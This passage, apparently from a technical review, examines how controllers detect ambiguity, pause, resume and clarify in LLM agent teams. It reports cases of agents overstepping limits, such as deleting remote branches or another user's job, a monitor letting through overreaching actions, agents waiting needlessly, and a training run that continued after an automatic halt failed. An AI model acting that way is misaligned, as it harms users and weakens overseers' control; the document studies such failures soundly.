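Before making any of these calculations, the controller has to detect that a step might be ambiguous. Suppose 10% of steps are ambiguous, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the clear ones. In 1,000 steps, it flags 90 of the 100 ambiguous steps and 90 of the 900 clear ones, so half its alarms are false.

We can calculate the effect on the team from the earlier figures if we assume that a guess at any ambiguous step is wrong 30% of the time, that redoing a wrong guess takes 30 actions, and that the controller asks a question, which takes 4 actions, after every alarm.

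| Controller | Questions asked | Cost of questions | Loss from wrong guesses | Total per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Detector described above | 180 | 720 | 90 | 810 |
| Perfect detector | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The imperfect detector reduces the original loss by only a tenth, and it sends the user 180 questions, half of them pointless. If clear steps were a little more common, or the penalty per question were 5 instead of 4, the team would do better without a controller.

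An alarm is better used as evidence for the decision rule. After an alarm, the chance that the step is ambiguous is 0.5, so the chance of a wrong guess is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, barely above the threshold of 0.13. A controller that could first run a quick check, such as looking for a data dictionary, would often do better to start there. These figures are only an illustration, and the size of the false-alarm problem in real teams depends on how good their detectors are.

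### Autonomic computing and the 2026 uncertainty framework

Engineers had a loop like this long before agent teams existed. In 2001, IBM began promoting autonomic computing, the idea that large computer systems should manage themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates a heartbeat without conscious effort. The standard design has four steps. Monitoring collects measurements, such as how quickly a website responds. Analysis compares them with a target and looks for the cause of any gap. Planning picks a change, such as adding two servers, and execution makes it. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the system, and the next round of monitoring shows whether the change helped.

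The control loop can be applied to agent teams quite easily, but it needs different measurements. A website's response time is a number with an obvious target, while no such number shows whether a team has understood its user.

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, February 2026) tries to fill this gap by making each uncertainty a record that the system can track. Its framework has roles close to the four steps. An observer collects data, a reasoner analyses it, an orchestrator decides what to do and a commander carries out the decision. Two other roles create and update the records.

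A record starts as "detected". It becomes "characterized" once the system has worked out the uncertainty's type, severity and risk, and "mitigated" while the system is trying to reduce the uncertainty. It can then become "resolved", or "escalated" to a person or a higher-level agent. The sixth state, "expired", records that someone made the decision despite the remaining uncertainty. Even an "expired" record would be an improvement for the revenue team. The planner might still choose calendar quarters without asking, but the reviewer could find that choice in a register.

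Zhang and colleagues developed the framework around software that interprets heart scans. In one of their examples, a general triage agent reads a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while a paediatric agent reads it as normal for a newborn. The orchestrator can respond to such conflicts by requiring more evidence, calling in a specialist agent, introducing arbitration or passing the case to a doctor. It can also postpone an action or split it into smaller, reversible steps. It treats patterns such as frequent human overrides and repeated escalation of the same issue as signs of a deeper problem.

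The framework covers nearly everything a controller would need to watch. But it chooses actions using policies and risk limits that people write in advance, not by comparing costs, and someone has to set those limits well. Zhang and colleagues say it made diagnostic reasoning more reliable, but their evidence is examples from the heart-scan system, not a measured comparison.

### Magentic-One's stall counter

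*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier controller, now mainly of historical interest, and reports an experiment with it. In this Microsoft system, an agent called the Orchestrator directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it.

The Orchestrator runs two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, it writes a task ledger with the known facts, the facts to look up or work out, some educated guesses and a plan. In the inner loop, it answers five questions before each step:

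- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should go next?
- What should that agent do or answer?

Whenever the team is looping or has stopped making progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter goes above two, the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop, considers what went wrong, and revises the facts and the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start on the new plan. The counter reduces false alarms, if crudely, by giving the agents a little time to recover from small errors. The threshold is the same whether replanning would throw away two minutes of work or two hours.

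To test the Orchestrator, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that only picked the next agent to speak. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search, fell by 31%. This suggests that central control helped, but the simpler version lacked the ledgers, planning, progress checks, loop detection and explicit instructions, so the experiment can't show how much the stall counter contributed.

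For an unclear task, the counter has a more basic limitation, which is that it detects teams that are stuck. The revenue team is never stuck. It would finish the wrong table at the first attempt, and the Orchestrator would probably find that the request was satisfied, with steady progress and no loops. Fourney and colleagues designed the system for tasks with a well-specified description, so this isn't really a fault, but a controller for vague requests needs other signals. (Some newer controllers also redesign the team itself, while the Orchestrator works with the agents it has.)

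### A controller borrowed from engineering

The most heavily tested of these controllers comes from *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, August 2026). They applied a PID controller, a classical feedback mechanism of the type used in cruise control, to two language-model agents. One agent was a chatbot on a simulated financial website. The other played a visitor whom the chatbot tried to persuade to contact a financial adviser.

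A PID controller measures the gap between a value and its target, and responds with the sum of three corrections. The proportional part (P) depends on the current gap, the integral part (I) on the gap added up over time, and the derivative part (D) on how fast the gap is changing. Here the value is the visitor's resistance, which the visitor agent reports after every turn. In an example from Liss and colleagues, the target is 0.15 and the visitor's resistance over four turns is 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. The current gap is 0.34 and the four gaps add up to 1.46. With the weights they use, the proportional part contributes 0.34 to the correction and the integral part 0.29, so the lack of movement nearly doubles the controller's response.

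A second component, a contextual bandit, learns from past results which of four sales approaches suits each kind of visitor. If resistance does not change for three turns, the system switches approach or ends the conversation, much like Magentic-One's counter.

In 60,425 simulated visits, the full system got 78.1% of visitors to contact an adviser with low resistance, compared with 46.1% for a chatbot that had only a prompt. The effect varied widely by type of visitor, and control can make results worse where they were already good. For two sceptical types, the rate rose by more than 60 percentage points from almost nothing. For bereaved visitors, it fell from 90.1% to 65.6%, because the system imposed a sales strategy where the plain chatbot had simply been sympathetic.

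The overall gain is hard to trust, though. A visitor counted as a success only if its final resistance score was below 0.40, and the PID controller limits which scores the visitor agent may report. While the score is falling, for example, the visitor cannot report a higher one than in the previous turn. The prompt-only chatbot had no such controller, so part of the gain may come from the controller holding down the score that defines success.

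Liss and colleagues also never tested the system with only the PID part removed. They attributed 97% of the variation between conditions to the choice of bandit and 3% to the simulation's assumptions about how resistance changes, so the contribution of feedback control is unknown. They acknowledge that real visitors don't report a resistance score and are much less predictable. A team working from a vague request has the same difficulty, because none of its members can report how far the team is from what the user meant.

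### Does the controller share the team's blind spots?

In Magentic-One's default version, GPT-4o ran the Orchestrator and every other agent that used a language model. Using one model is convenient, but the Orchestrator may then misread a request in the same way as the agents it supervises.

The danger is greatest when the controller has to estimate the probability of error itself. If the planner interprets "quarterly" as calendar quarters without identifying an alternative, a controller that runs on the same model and processes the same sentence may well miss the ambiguity too. It would then estimate a probability of error near the 0.05 in the earlier example and continue without requesting clarification.

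It is unclear how often this happens. Fourney and colleagues also tried a stronger model, o1-preview, for both the Orchestrator's outer loop and the Coder, and the score on GAIA rose from 32% to 38%. Because both components changed and the margins of error overlap, this is very little evidence about whether a different model makes a better supervisor. In the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents often held on to a wrong framing, which gives some indirect reason for concern.

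However, agents that run on the same model don't always make the same mistakes. In the Argonne experiment, changing only the prompt made a model far less likely to approve an answer. Giving the controller different information probably helps more than changing its prompt. A controller that sees the "fiscal_quarter" column beside the user's request has a reason for doubt that the planner didn't have, even if both run on the same model.

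A controller can also work without a language model. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Craft to Constitution*, argue for a governor made of fixed rules outside the model, because an agent that polices itself depends on the same unreliable reasoning that caused the problem. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses such a controller for tax cases. It keeps two ledgers in the style of Magentic-One, but it makes no model calls and uses ordinary code to assign the work, check the format of the results and retry failures up to a fixed limit.

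This works for the tax cases because the order of the subtasks is known in advance. Code can't misread "quarterly", but it can flag the word as ambiguous only if a programmer has anticipated the ambiguity. A rule that says "ask if the request mentions quarters and the database has a fiscal calendar" would solve the revenue team's problem, but it wouldn't help the next user, who asks for a list of "top customers".

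## Pausing: stopping work without losing it

In the cost comparison for the revenue team, pausing alone was worse than carrying on. A pause is useful because it prevents damage while someone finds out what the user meant. If the executor is about to email the table to the board, the controller can hold the email and ask the user. The team loses only a little time if the table turns out to be right.

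Pausing works only if the team can resume where it stopped. An agent that stops halfway through a database update may leave half the rows changed, and if it restarts without a record of its work, it may repeat some of it.

### The steps of a safe pause

Suppose the controller pauses the revenue team just before the email goes out, while the executor is still running a query for last year's figures.

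1. Stop new actions. The controller refuses any further model calls or tool calls from the agents it is pausing.
2. Deal with actions already running. The query only reads data, so the controller can cancel it. If the executor were changing the database, the controller should let it finish or undo the whole change.
3. Save the state, which includes the plan, the task list, the messages and all finished work.
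4. Hold outgoing effects. The email waits in a queue with anything else that would leave the team's workspace.
5. Tell whoever must decide. Here that is the user, who needs to know what is on hold and why.
6. State what would end the pause. For example, the team resumes when the user names the type of quarter, and if there is no answer by 5 p.m. it sends the user both tables and the board nothing.

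Without the last step, a pause can easily turn into an abandoned task.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends the job's identifier to this system, and the software that runs the model then rejects the job's next request for output. The delay comes from a cache in the permission check. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the central system goes down.

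The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's own research jobs, such as training and evaluation, not to agent teams that its customers run. It also covers only the model's output, so a command that an agent has already started could presumably keep running. An email takes much less than 35 seconds to send, so the controller has to hold each email before it goes out.

A halt order can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a person acknowledged an alert about an OpenAI run within minutes, but the automatic stop did not work and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

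### What to save and what to check on return

LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, saves a checkpoint (a snapshot of the run's state) after each round of steps. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that a resumed run keeps everything from before the checkpoint and repeats everything after it, including model calls and tool calls. If the executor sent the email and the team stopped before the next checkpoint, resuming could send it again. CrewAI, another framework, does not repeat tasks that the checkpoint records as complete, but this does not protect a task that was only half done. A common remedy is to give each outgoing action an identifier and check it against a list of actions already taken.

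Repeating a model call is also risky, because the model may answer differently the second time. The planner could switch to fiscal quarters when half the table already uses calendar quarters.

Ordinary bugs can also prevent an agent from resuming correctly. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites a report of a LangGraph interrupt that failed because of an extra empty turn. The paper proposes a machine-checked contract for stopping and resuming.

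*NORA* (2026), a research agent for spatial data, keeps a fairly typical saved state in a file that records the phase, round, scores, status and time. Without that file, a five-round refinement that crashed in round three would have to restart from round one. *StructAgent* (2026) aims to keep the smallest set of current requirements that captures the progress so far, so the agent can resume without replaying its whole history.

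A short record is easier for a person to read, but on an unclear task it can present a guess as a requirement. If the planner assumed that "Q1 is January to March" and the record lists this as a requirement, an agent that resumes from the record has even less reason to doubt it than the executor had. The saved state should therefore label any assumptions.

Circumstances can also change while the team is paused. Late refunds may alter the revenue figures, or the board may have already met. NORA treats checkpoints older than 24 hours as stale. A single limit is simple, but it doesn't account for how quickly different data goes out of date. Last year's closed accounts can still be used after a month, while a stock level may be wrong within minutes.

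Permission can go out of date as well. A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action, especially after a delay. For the revenue team, this means an approval given before the pause shouldn't automatically cover an email sent after it.

### One agent, one branch or the whole team

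If the only worry is the email, the controller can pause the executor while the reviewer keeps checking the arithmetic. If the worry is the type of quarter, the controller needs to pause the whole branch, which is every agent whose work depends on the answer. Otherwise an agent that draws charts from the table would keep charting the wrong months. An agent writing about staff numbers could continue. Stopping the whole team makes sense when the doubt affects everything, or when nobody yet knows how much of the work could be affected.

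To pause a branch, the controller also has to find all the agents in it and signal each one. Reid and colleagues warn that when a system stops a supervising agent, the subagents it started may keep running unnoticed. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every subagent, with time limits to catch any it misses.

### When agents wait for each other

Pausing one agent can accidentally stop others. For example, the planner may pause until the executor reports which calendar the database uses, while the executor waits for a finished plan before opening the database. Both agents then wait forever without making an error or repeating a step. This is a deadlock, in which each agent in a group waits for another member to act first.

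*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the classic version of this problem, the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once, nobody can eat. At each step, an agent could grab a fork, release what it held or wait.

When all five agents moved at once without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini again under different rules.

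| Change | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Half the agents take the right fork first, half the left | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

One round of messages probably fails because the agents all announce their plans at the same time and can't adjust them. The result for ten agents is less impressive than it looks, because a deadlock in this test means that every fork is taken and nobody has two, which is less likely to happen by chance with ten forks. Random agents also deadlocked less often in the larger group. Each condition had only 20 or 30 runs, and newer models may do better. The fixed order is still the safest remedy because, if the agents obey it, they can't end up waiting for each other in a circle, whatever the model.

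Claude Opus 4.5 had a different problem, which was unnecessary waiting. It failed in 60% of runs even when the agents took turns, a setting in which random moves never failed. It chose to wait so often that many runs reached the time limit. An agent that waits out of caution can hold up its team even when nothing is blocking the work.

A controller can guard against both problems by recording which agents are waiting for which others and checking for circular waits. It should also put a time limit on every wait and release whatever a paused agent holds. In a Claude Code team, for example, a task claimed by a paused teammate would block every task that depends on it.

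### Who starts the pause

An agent, the controller or a person can start a pause. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best data on pauses started by agents and by people. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for stopping in 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions from Claude Code sessions. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
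|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To collect diagnostics or the results of tests | 21% | Claude was too slow, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
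| To have an action approved first | 11% | They had new requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops are due to vague requests, although stopping to offer a choice of approaches can also clarify what a user wants. More worryingly, people corrected Claude or gave it context it lacked in 32% of interruptions. Some were presumably telling Claude something it should have stopped to ask about.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study did not compare outcomes on the same tasks with and without a stop, so it can't establish whether the stops were well timed or necessary. It also covers only one product, used mostly for programming, and no teams with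 fixed roles.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a controller can pause the agent. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a separate model checks potentially risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If it can't ask a user, it ends the process.

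The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. A mistaken block usually leads to only one retry, so false alarms do much less harm than they would if each one sent a question to the user.

It also let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A controller can misinterpret a vague request like this when deciding whether to pause.

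### Approval fatigue and where to put the pause

Asking a person every time is the obvious way to avoid such mistakes, but people may approve frequent requests without checking them carefully. By default, Claude Code requests approval before it runs a command or changes a file, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that repeated requests wear down scrutiny until people approve by reflex, and Willison considers it clear that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe.

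To check for the problem, Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations slip known bad actions into the stream of requests and count how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend limiting each reviewer's load. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

Claude Code users seem to move away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems reasonable, though they may also be attempting harder tasks.

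Watching works well when people can undo a mistake they notice late, but it is much less useful for actions like sending an email to the board. Pauses for approval are therefore best placed just before irreversible steps, which appear to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible. A controller that paused before each one would make about 8 approval requests per 1,000 actions. The rate would probably be higher for a team that mainly writes to customers, since almost half the sample was software engineering, where people can reverse most edits.

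In two cases adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a vague request became dangerous at the last step. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

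A pause before the deletion would have given both users a chance to object, provided someone or something had recognised that the deletion was irreversible. Agents sometimes mistake a shared resource for a test copy, which is one reason to keep certain permissions fixed instead of relying on the agents' judgement.

A late pause can prevent harm but not wasted work. By the time the revenue team is ready to email the board, it has already built the wrong table. The user may still miss the mistake if the controller asks only "Send this table to the board?" A better request would be "This table uses calendar quarters. Send it to the board?"

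## Clarifying: what to ask, whom to ask and when

A question at the start would have kept the revenue team from building the wrong table. To ask it, the controller has to notice that information is missing, work out who has it, and word the question so that the reply resolves the uncertainty. Agents have trouble with all three steps, and many ask too late or not at all.

### From a gap to an answer

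Clarifying takes five steps: noticing the gap, checking whether the team can fill it without the user, framing a question, asking it, and passing the answer to every agent it affects.

Designers can help a controller notice gaps by making agents report their uncertainty as they work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent outputs uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 with each action. This reveals only the gaps an agent suspects, so a planner that never considers fiscal quarters will report that it is certain.

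The second step spares the user unnecessary questions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together leave more than one course of action open. The same request can therefore be underspecified in one company but not in another. For example, if the revenue team's files include a rule that all reports use fiscal quarters, the agent doesn't need to ask whether "quarter" means fiscal or calendar.

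Suppose searching for such a rule takes 1 action and answers the question half the time. Searching first then takes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 actions on average, compared with 4 for asking the user immediately. If the search succeeded less than a quarter of the time, asking immediately would take fewer actions on average.

Whom to ask depends on what information is missing. The executor can report which columns the database has, and the company's conventions may be in a file. But if nobody has written down which quarters the user wants, the agents have to ask the user.

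The question should then distinguish between the possible meanings. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* quotes a good example from GPT-5.2: "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to ask broader questions, such as "Could you clarify what format you'd like the output in?" For the revenue team, naming the months would be even better, because a user who might answer "the usual ones" when asked about quarters can easily choose between January to March and February to April.

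Agents often bundle several questions into one. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions. The fault it flagged most often was poor question quality, mainly because of bundling. It flagged this fault in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions and 45% of those in which Gemini 3 Flash did. The judging may have been strict, but a user who gets three questions at once may well answer only the first.

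The last step, passing on the user's answer, is easy to forget. If the request for fiscal quarters reaches only the planner, the reviewer may still check the table against the old plan. The controller should record the answer where every agent can see it, label it as the user's decision, and put any finished work based on the other interpretation back on the task list.

### Choosing the most informative question

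When several things are unclear, a controller can rank the possible questions by expected information gain, which is how much uncertainty an answer would remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H. It is zero when one possibility is certain, and 1 bit when two are equally likely. For a question Q about the user's goal G, with possible answers a,

expected gain of Q = H(G) − Σ p(a | Q) · H(G | Q, a)

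Suppose the revenue planner assigns a 0.3 chance that the user wants fiscal quarters and a 0.05 chance that they want revenue before refunds instead of after them. If the user answers reliably, asking about the quarters would remove 0.88 bits of uncertainty and asking about refunds would remove 0.29. Asking "Do you have any other preferences?" would remove no uncertainty if the user would reply "no" whichever table they had in mind.

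Information gain doesn't measure how much rework a mistake would cause, though. If a wrong choice about refunds meant 300 actions of rework, guessing would add an expected 0.05 × 300 = 15 actions, compared with 9 for guessing about the quarters. The refund question would then be worth more under the controller's general decision rule, even though its information gain is smaller.

It is also hard to calculate the gain directly, because a real user could have an enormous number of goals and could answer in any words. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid the calculation by training a separate model, the clarifier, to ask good questions. During training they know the user's true goal, so they can reward each question by how much more probable that goal becomes:

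reward = (1/L) · [log P(goal | context, question, answer) − log P(goal | context)]

Here L is the length of the goal in tokens. If the clarifier stays silent, nothing changes and the reward is zero. The simulated user reveals a fact only in reply to a specific, relevant question; otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards for generic questions.

Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier on simulated customer-service tasks with vague requests. Across five agents, it raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps per task. In a closer comparison, agents succeeded 15.4% of the time with no clarifier, 14.9% with an untrained one that asked 4.2 times per task, and 17.8% with a trained one that asked 1.3 times. These gains are small, and the test was small too, with the improvement of 3 percentage points on the 50 airline tasks amounting to only one or two tasks. The more convincing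 result is that the untrained clarifier's questions didn't help.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also found that question-answering models that were only prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method therefore rewards the decision to ask and the quality of the question separately.

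### When the answer arrives late

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study by PwC researchers, measured this effect on 84 tasks that each lacked some information. The missing information came in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", sent after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed on average with full instructions. In two further conditions, the agent had full instructions from the start or never got the missing information. The study included 6,048 runs, with three attempts per condition.

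The agents couldn't ask questions themselves, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps at each point, not how well agents ask. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for some tasks, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded on two of the benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests tool use in short runs of 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software.

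| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
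| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal was almost as good as full instructions, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the run and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without more detail the agents produced JSON. An agent that learned early on that the user wanted CSV wrote CSV. When the answer came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished the task in the wrong format.

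Information about inputs lost its value more gradually and still had some until about halfway. Agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look.

The results don't support the abstract's further claim that after the midpoint, an answer of any type leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The clearest case of harm is input information given at 90% on MCP-Atlas, where success was 0.25, compared with 0.33 without it. That is a difference of about two of the 28 task-model pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, information about goals, inputs and constraints still helped at 90%. For constraints, success was 0.68 with the late answer and 0.56 with none.

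However, the SWE-Bench Pro figures may overstate the benefit of late answers. Some of its tasks took only one action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the first action. An agent without the missing information may also work for longer, so "90%" could come well before the end. The groups are small, which is probably why some agents that got the information partway through did better than agents that had it from the start.

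The third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company. It shows little about timing because agents rarely succeeded on it even with full instructions, but it does provide a measure of wasted work, which is the share of actions before the message that a fully informed agent would not have taken. This share rose from 0% when the message came 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% when it came at 90%. These figures are upper limits on waste, since some of the extra actions were useful exploration.

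### How long a question stays worth asking

The researchers explain these patterns with a simple bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of the missing information at time t, and C(t) is the share of the work already committed to some interpretation of the task. If a third of the work has gone into one interpretation, the information can be worth at most two thirds of what it was worth at the start. This bound assumes that agents can't undo committed work. The value can fall faster than the bound if fitting a late answer into half-finished work causes new problems.

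The paper defines C(t) slightly differently, as the share of actions so far that depend on the missing information. This doesn't quite work, because if the first action depends on that information, the share is already 100% and the bound drops to zero, even with nearly the whole task still to do. Measuring C(t) as a share of the whole task avoids this.

For the revenue team, an answer at the start saves the 9 expected actions calculated earlier, and this saving falls linearly as the controller waits. If the controller asks after t actions, it can save only the remaining 30 − t, so asking saves an expected 0.3 × (30 − t) actions and still takes 4.

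| Actions already taken | Expected saving | Saving minus the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | +5.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| 16 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| 17 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

The question is worth asking only before about action 17. After that, the team would do better to finish the table and redo it if the user complains.

That advice is based only on rework. If we instead use the earlier loss of 100 actions, which includes the harm done at the board meeting, a question after all 30 actions would still save an expected 0.3 × 70 = 21 actions. The controller should then ask even at the last moment, so a pause before the email can be worthwhile even when a late question about the work alone isn't.

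Agents also can't always ask at the start, because some gaps only show up during the work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with information missing. It asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but about 11% when it had only the task description. The revenue planner also has only the task description, since it writes the plan before anyone has opened the database. A sensible compromise is to let an agent take a quick look at the data, then ask before the team builds anything.

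### Asking too much and too little

The same PwC researchers ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is much too late for a question about the goal.

The models were told that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the question tool, which makes Gemini's failure to ask more striking. But the rates seem to depend heavily on the setup. When Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on tasks from the same benchmark, the models asked questions in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs.

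Pu and colleagues built 285 underspecified tasks by removing information from complete ones, and compared results with and without a simulated user who could supply the missing information. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and its success rate rose from 42% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 percentage points while asking in 73% of runs, and improved more than twice as much per question. But on SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

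Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much therefore depends on how much the user minds. Agents can partly adjust to this. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When they described the user as very busy, it asked 124, but it did noticeably worse work, and its gain on a measure of partial progress fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

HiL-Bench penalises both faults. It has 300 programming and database tasks with 1,131 gaps between them, in the form of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. The agents can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions that target one of these gaps. The score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that hit a gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about):

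Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks about everything scores poorly. If it finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, which gives an F1 score of 14.5%.

Trinh and colleagues found that models asked for missing information poorly in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the missing information, though just over half its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Overall, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when given full information and only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

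That drop exaggerates how badly the agents asked. A task has almost four gaps on average, and the agent has to close all of them to succeed. An agent that finds each of four gaps 61% of the time will find all four in only about 14% of runs, if finding one gap doesn't affect its chances of finding the others. Noticing slightly more gaps can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks completed.

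Models have improved a lot since then. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and Grok 4.7 scores 76.0. These appear to be percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Part of the increase probably comes from changes to the test or its setup, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original paper and 38% on the leaderboard. But the best models still score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard.

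The instructions for HiL-Bench tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when stuck. Newer evidence suggests that agents ask much less without such a prompt. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks, each with full instructions and in six incomplete versions. The models ran in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with full instructions.

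| What was wrong with the instructions | Runs with a question | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |

Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, so even good answers to the questions they asked would have closed less than half of the gap. They asked less often about ambiguous goals than about missing ones, which is consistent with Pu and colleagues' earlier finding about vague wording. The kinds of ambiguity that a word like "quarterly" creates prompted a question in only about 6% to 12% of runs.

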